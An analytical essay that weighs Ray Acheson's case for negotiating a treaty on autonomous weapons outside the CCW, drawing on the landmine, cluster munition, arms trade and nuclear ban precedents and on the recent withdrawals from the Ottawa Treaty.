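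They may have had tactical reasons. A vote of 166 to 3 makes Russia look isolated, whereas a vote of 98 to 40 would show how divided governments are. The Group's mandate also ran until the end of 2026, and states trying to win over the United States in Geneva might not have wanted to start a rival negotiation in New York.

Whatever the reasons, this qualifies Acheson's third premise. The Assembly's voting rule removes the obstacle Acheson focuses on, but a majority still has to use it. Acheson remarked in 2012 that many governments call for disarmament and then resist ways around the institution that blocks it, which describes these four years fairly well.

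### Does a second track set Geneva back?

In May 2025 Australia, speaking for 21 states, said that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States also objected to any "parallel" work. Acheson points out that these four have systematically blocked meaningful results in the Group, which gives reason to doubt their stated concern for it. Their objection could still be right, however, and Australia's much larger group shared it.

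The worry is reasonable, because small foreign ministries have few people to send to two sets of meetings, and the two drafts could diverge. Governments that dislike the subject could tell each forum to wait for the other. It would also be a problem if the main military powers took only one of the forums seriously. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* points out that preventing harm from these weapons requires engaging with the states willing to inflict it.

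According to Acheson, most participants in New York replied that the two tracks complement each other. The chair of the Group had said much the same in Vienna. His statement, published by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament as *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, described the earlier conferences outside the CCW as "of immense value" because they spread knowledge and showed where positions overlapped. His view is good evidence because he was running the process that the outside meetings were said to damage.

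The record since 2023 also supports his view. Sixteen days after the First Committee's first vote, the CCW's parties agreed on a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, which was better than any earlier mandate. Four months after the New York consultations, 42 states declared the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the Group adopted its elements. None of this proves that the outside pressure helped, because the Group might have made the same progress anyway. But serious harm from a second track should have shown some sign by now, and there has been none.

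The reply works as a defence of conferences and consultations, which feed ideas into Geneva and leave the decisions there. It is weaker as a defence of negotiations in New York, because states would then be writing a treaty that competes with whatever the CCW produces by 2028, and they could hardly call that a complement. In September 2025, 42 states offered to negotiate "within the CCW", as Automated Decision Research notes, which suggests that they shared this concern.

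States could move the talks to another forum without drafting a new text from scratch. Blanchard and Goussac advise states that want an instrument to build on the chair's rolling text, whatever forum they prefer. If negotiators in New York took up that text, they would have to choose between the elements that everyone accepted in September 2026 and an earlier version from before the last-minute deletions. The United States would find it harder to disown the agreed elements, but the earlier version would be closer to what most supporters want.

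### Leaving the CCW or using whichever forum works

Some advocates have given up on the CCW talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged France to back negotiations "outside the CCW" and called this the only realistic way to get strong legal standards soon. In Vienna, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the CCW process "a dead end" and said states should negotiate in the General Assembly.

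Others want to use both the General Assembly and the CCW. The ICRC asked states to call for negotiations through a First Committee resolution and also to use the Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) similarly recommended in August a declaration of intent in New York in the autumn and a mandate for a CCW protocol in November.

Acheson is closer to this second position. They clearly like the Assembly's voting rule, but their May 2025 editorial puts "versus" in quotation marks in its heading on the Assembly and the Group, as if to distance themselves from the idea that the two are rivals. The editorial ends by demanding that states "establish and conclude negotiations for a legally binding instrument". Acheson reported that Amnesty International had just asked for a General Assembly resolution to start negotiations the following year, but Acheson's own demand named no forum.

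Eight months later Acheson was reporting in detail on the CCW draft. Observers at the January 2026 meeting objected to a paragraph that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for work on countermeasures. They also objected that the draft recommended legal reviews and testing instead of requiring them, and some wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people. These details matter only if the text might become law, so the report may suggest some faith in the forum, but it is weak evidence because reporting on such meetings is Acheson's job.

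Acheson therefore wants to use whichever forum will negotiate. They do not ask governments to leave the Convention, and a state could negotiate in New York while still taking part in it. In December 2021 Acheson told the parties to negotiate or accept that the work would continue elsewhere. The Associated Press reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed only to more talks, with no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. By Acheson's 2021 condition, the work should now move to another forum.

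## The landmine and nuclear ban treaties as precedents

Acheson relies mostly on precedents to support the third and fourth premises, that another forum can produce a treaty and that the treaty is worth having without the objectors. Three times since 1996, states that could not get a ban in a consensus forum have negotiated one elsewhere without a veto. In August 2018 Acheson asked whether governments would act on autonomous weapons over American and Russian objections, as they had on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The precedents are good evidence that states can make such treaties, but much weaker evidence that the treaties change the conduct of states that refuse to join.

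### From the CCW to Ottawa

In the early 1990s, mines laid in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia were killing and maiming civilians, and the ICRC and several UN agencies called for a total ban. The CCW's first Review Conference ended in 1996 with an amended protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, later said that the consensus rule had left the talks "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members". Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which quotes him, uses the history of the ban treaties to argue for negotiating an autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW.

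In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa. Only governments that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations could take part. At the end, Axworthy challenged them to negotiate a treaty and return to sign it in December 1997. They worked on the text in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, and finished it in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty that year could negotiate in Oslo, and the rest could only observe. The United States asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners successfully lobbied against all of these.

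More than 120 states signed the Ottawa Treaty that December. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and gives its parties four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land.

The Oslo rules allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds majority, but the delegates never voted. The entry condition may have mattered as much as the voting rule, because it kept out governments that did not want a ban. Acheson says more about voting, whereas Human Rights Watch puts a "common purpose" first among the four features it thinks made these processes work. The General Assembly could not impose such a condition on its members. If Russia and the United States attended negotiations there, they could propose amendments that would weaken the treaty and press their allies to support them.

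### Cluster munitions and the arms trade

Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which lie unexploded for years. At the CCW's third Review Conference in 2006, months after Israel used them widely in Lebanon, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start a process outside the CCW. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the aim of a ban, and in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, again without a vote. The 46 states that supported Norway's process at the start were fewer than half the 98 that wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

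The Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions on international arms sales but does not ban any weapon. A UN conference negotiated it by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), Acheson describes working with other campaigners for six years to get a provision on gender-based violence into the treaty.

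This could become the most useful precedent if the CCW's parties finish a text by 2028 and Russia alone objects on the last day. The other states could then ask the UN General Assembly to adopt that text without starting new negotiations.

### The nuclear ban

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its parties, including five states with nuclear weapons, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Its review conferences work by consensus and had produced no such negotiations by 2013. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on how nuclear explosions affect people and the environment, and 127 states joined a pledge to work towards prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons.

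After the 2015 review conference failed to agree on a final declaration, 138 states voted in the General Assembly to set up a working group, which recommended negotiating a ban. In October 2016 the First Committee approved a negotiating mandate by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The negotiations took four weeks in New York, one in March 2017 and three in June and July. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. On 7 July the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection alone could have blocked the treaty.

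The General Assembly has been reluctant to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, but in 2016 it passed the nuclear mandate despite a divided vote, and that mandate led to a treaty within nine months. However, the Assembly route gave campaigners less access. The nuclear negotiators excluded them and the ICRC from the closed meetings that settled the final text, whereas states had treated them almost as equals in the landmine and cluster munition talks.

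### How a ban is meant to affect states that refuse it

In 2014, before the nuclear ban treaty existed, the French ambassador accused supporters of a ban of being ideological and wanting "to stigmatize and not to seek solutions". Acheson (2014), in *Mighty rivers and "seemingly impenetrable stones"*, replied that stigma is part of the solution, because societies make progress by condemning bad behaviour and then building norms and laws on that judgement. Acheson expected nuclear weapons to disappear once the rest of the world had rejected their supposed value, so a ban did not have to wait for the nuclear-armed states to change their minds. Acheson (2014) wrote in *Overcoming intransigence* that a ban "might be just the thing to unlock" these states' intransigence.

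In *Banning the bomb, smashing the patriarchy*, Acheson argues that the association of weapons with power is one of the main obstacles to disarmament, and that ideas about masculinity help sustain that association. If a government keeps a weapon partly for status, a treaty that makes the weapon shameful removes some of the benefit of keeping it, even if that government never signs.

Acheson also expects a ban to work through investors and military alliances. Acheson's article in The Nation, *How Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons Changed the World* (2018), reports that the Belgian bank KBC and Deutsche Bank had decided to exclude makers of nuclear weapons, and that Norway and the Netherlands had withdrawn pension money from them. Some American allies host US nuclear weapons or rely on them in their defence plans, and *How we learned to stop playing with blocks and ban nuclear weapons* (Acheson,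 2014) cites Palau's argument that a ban could lead states to give up both practices. Acheson also points to pressure from city councils and members of parliament in countries whose governments reject the treaty.

Acheson also treats opponents' reaction to the nuclear ban as evidence of its effect. The United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty, told them they had made a "strategic error" and urged them to withdraw. In *Nuclear Weapons Have Always Been Immoral. Now They're Illegal* (The Nation, 2020), Acheson asks why a government would go to such trouble over a treaty that will not affect it. The letter is good evidence that Washington expected the treaty to have some effect, perhaps on its allies, but not that the effect occurred.

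In an October 2018 article, Acheson cited the earlier bans and called a legal ban the best way to stigmatise autonomous weapons. That year, the United States told the CCW that governments must not "stigmatize new technologies", so it evidently regards stigma as a real disadvantage.

Acheson makes the arguments about finance and allies in writing about nuclear weapons, and applying them to autonomous weapons is an inference. Financial pressure looks harder to use against autonomous weapons. A bank can easily drop a company that makes cluster bombs, but it would hesitate to drop a large software company whose customers are mostly civilian. Such a company's workers may have more influence than its investors. Acheson's article mentions 4,000 Google employees who asked their company to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to apply AI to drone operations.

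Pressure on allies might work better for autonomous weapons than it did for nuclear weapons. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, but Belgium co-sponsored the November 2026 proposal for a protocol on autonomous weapons, and Klare listed Germany in 2024 among the states that preferred to negotiate outside the CCW.

### The effect on non-parties

The treaties have clearly changed what most of their members do. By 2022, parties to the Ottawa Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and reportedly no party to the cluster munitions convention had used the weapon since 2008. Demining continues, and 163 square kilometres were cleared in 2025, according to the demining charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

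Evidence of how these treaties affect countries that have not joined them comes mainly from campaigners. In an interview with Acheson for the Carnegie Council's *Banning Nuclear Weapons with 2017 Nobel Peace Prize Winner ICAN* (2017), Beatrice Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the Ottawa Treaty had changed how the United States, Russia and China behaved and had cut off the market for mines. She pointed out that Textron, the last American producer of cluster munitions, had stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. Human Rights Watch says that many of the 47 non-parties with cluster munitions were phasing them out.

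Textron is the best of these examples because it gave up a product that its own government, which had not joined the treaty, still allowed. The claim about mines is less convincing evidence of the treaty's influence. The United States had suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot explain all of its restraint.

This restraint has also weakened in wartime. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Russia has mined Ukraine extensively, and mines and unexploded ordnance may now contaminate almost a quarter of the country, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Worldwide, mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of this toll to new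 use, production and acquisition of mines. Stigma seems to work best on weapons that a government can do without, and a government that expects a major war may not think it can do without autonomous weapons.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the TPNW, and Acheson wrote in 2020 that all nine were building up their arsenals. In the 2023 interview, Acheson said the treaty was "absolutely" a success. Acheson argued that its existence was already an achievement because opponents had tried to stop it at every stage, and that it had led to new debates in parliaments and new divestment. Acheson said this would still be true if all nine states had nuclear weapons in ten years. When the interviewer mentioned that someone had credited the treaty with a NATO secretary-general's criticism of nuclear threats, Acheson joked that the campaign claims everything.

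The treaty exists, so the diplomats who said it would never happen were wrong. But if it counts as a success whether or not anyone disarms, its success cannot show that stigma leads to disarmament. Acheson says that norms change slowly, sometimes with little visible change until a sudden shift at the end. That may be right, but Acheson wants a treaty on autonomous weapons before armies adopt them, and a change in norms that takes decades would come too late to prevent that.

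### The withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the Ottawa Treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The treaty had 164 parties in 2022, so it still has around 160. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats and describes them as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

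In March 2019, Finland reminded the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva that the CCW's preamble stresses the participation of "militarily significant states". In *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up*, Acheson (2019) answered that diplomats had used the same argument for decades to delay a nuclear ban. Acheson called it "Kafka-level absurd" that governments able to destroy the world should have more say over its security. This is a strong argument about who should make the rules, but it does not help Finland decide which weapons to give up while Russia keeps them.

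The Ottawa Treaty bound the five governments that withdrew, since they had to leave before they could lay mines again. But their withdrawals suggest that a ban is fragile among the neighbours of a hostile state that has not joined. The same governments would probably hesitate to give up autonomous weapons if Russia kept its own.

Any treaty that Russia stays out of has this problem, and Russia could also decline to join a CCW protocol. The withdrawals therefore weaken Acheson's fourth premise but don't give states a reason to stay in the CCW.

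### Banning a function of software

An army can count its landmines and destroy them in front of witnesses, but autonomy is a function of software. A drone might have one mode in which a person chooses each target and another in which the drone does, and an update could add the second mode without changing how the drone looks. Armies have a reason to want both modes. Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons can keep operating where the signal to the operator is lost, as often happens near the front in Ukraine.

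Some supporters of a ban accept that this makes the earlier campaigns harder to repeat. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares has belonged to the Stop Killer Robots campaign since 2015. Its paper *The Machines Aren't Waiting* says that the campaign built on the landmine precedent but that the audience and the issues are "far more challenging this time".

Definition has been less of a problem since September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. Verification remains difficult, but states can ban a weapon without strict verification. The Ottawa Treaty relies heavily on states' own reports to the UN Secretary-General, and the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspections. Cheating would be easier to hide with autonomous weapons than with mines, which leave fragments that show they were used, because the wreckage of a drone may not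 show whether a person or a program chose the target.

The landmine and nuclear treaties each ban a whole category of weapon, but most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban some of them and regulate the rest, which would leave many lawful. A weapon is harder to stigmatize when its legality depends on how people configure and supervise it. The total ban that Acheson prefers would avoid this problem, but fewer states support it. A ban on systems that target people might be the most practical way to keep the rule simple.

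### The case for a more lenient treaty

Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, writing in 2024 as a research intern at VCDNP, thinks the strict approach is a mistake. According to VCDNP's summary, he argues that supporters who press ahead without the hesitant states risk "fatally harming" the existing talks and producing a treaty with little practical effect. He advises them to stay in the talks and aim for a lenient binding treaty, with stricter voluntary measures alongside it. He admits that even this might not achieve what they want.

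Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, says both sides describe the choice with a "ban or bust" mentality that hides the range of outcomes governments are considering. His research with a colleague found that officials were weighing how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights as well as the law of war, and whether to build them up gradually. Some officials think even a political declaration would help, because it could influence behaviour and prepare the way for later law. Blanchard acknowledges that discussing these options openly might reveal either more or less agreement than states expect.

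Human Rights Watch had answered much of this in 2022, arguing that any state could join negotiations outside the CCW if it accepted their purpose. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the process that banned them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. When the military powers stayed away, as they did from the nuclear talks, the other states could write stricter rules. The cluster munition figures are good evidence against the claim that only states with nothing to give up join such talks. But the United States, Russia and China, the countries Hoppenbrouwers is most concerned about, did not take part.

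The Review Conference of November 2026 partly tested his advice, because supporters of a treaty repeatedly softened their text and Russia still refused to negotiate. The concessions may have had more effect on the United States, but Russia's objection alone can block agreement in the CCW.

States could follow Hoppenbrouwers' advice on content and Acheson's on the forum by negotiating a lenient treaty outside the CCW. The Arms Trade Treaty suggests that such a treaty could attract some military powers, though not all of them and not always permanently. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and signed it, but renounced its signature in 2019. China joined in 2020, and Russia never signed.

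Human Rights Watch said that the non-binding codes proposed in 2022 would legitimise any autonomous weapon that met their guidelines. A permissive treaty could do the same with greater authority, and governments could then cite it to defend weapons that Acheson wants to stigmatise.
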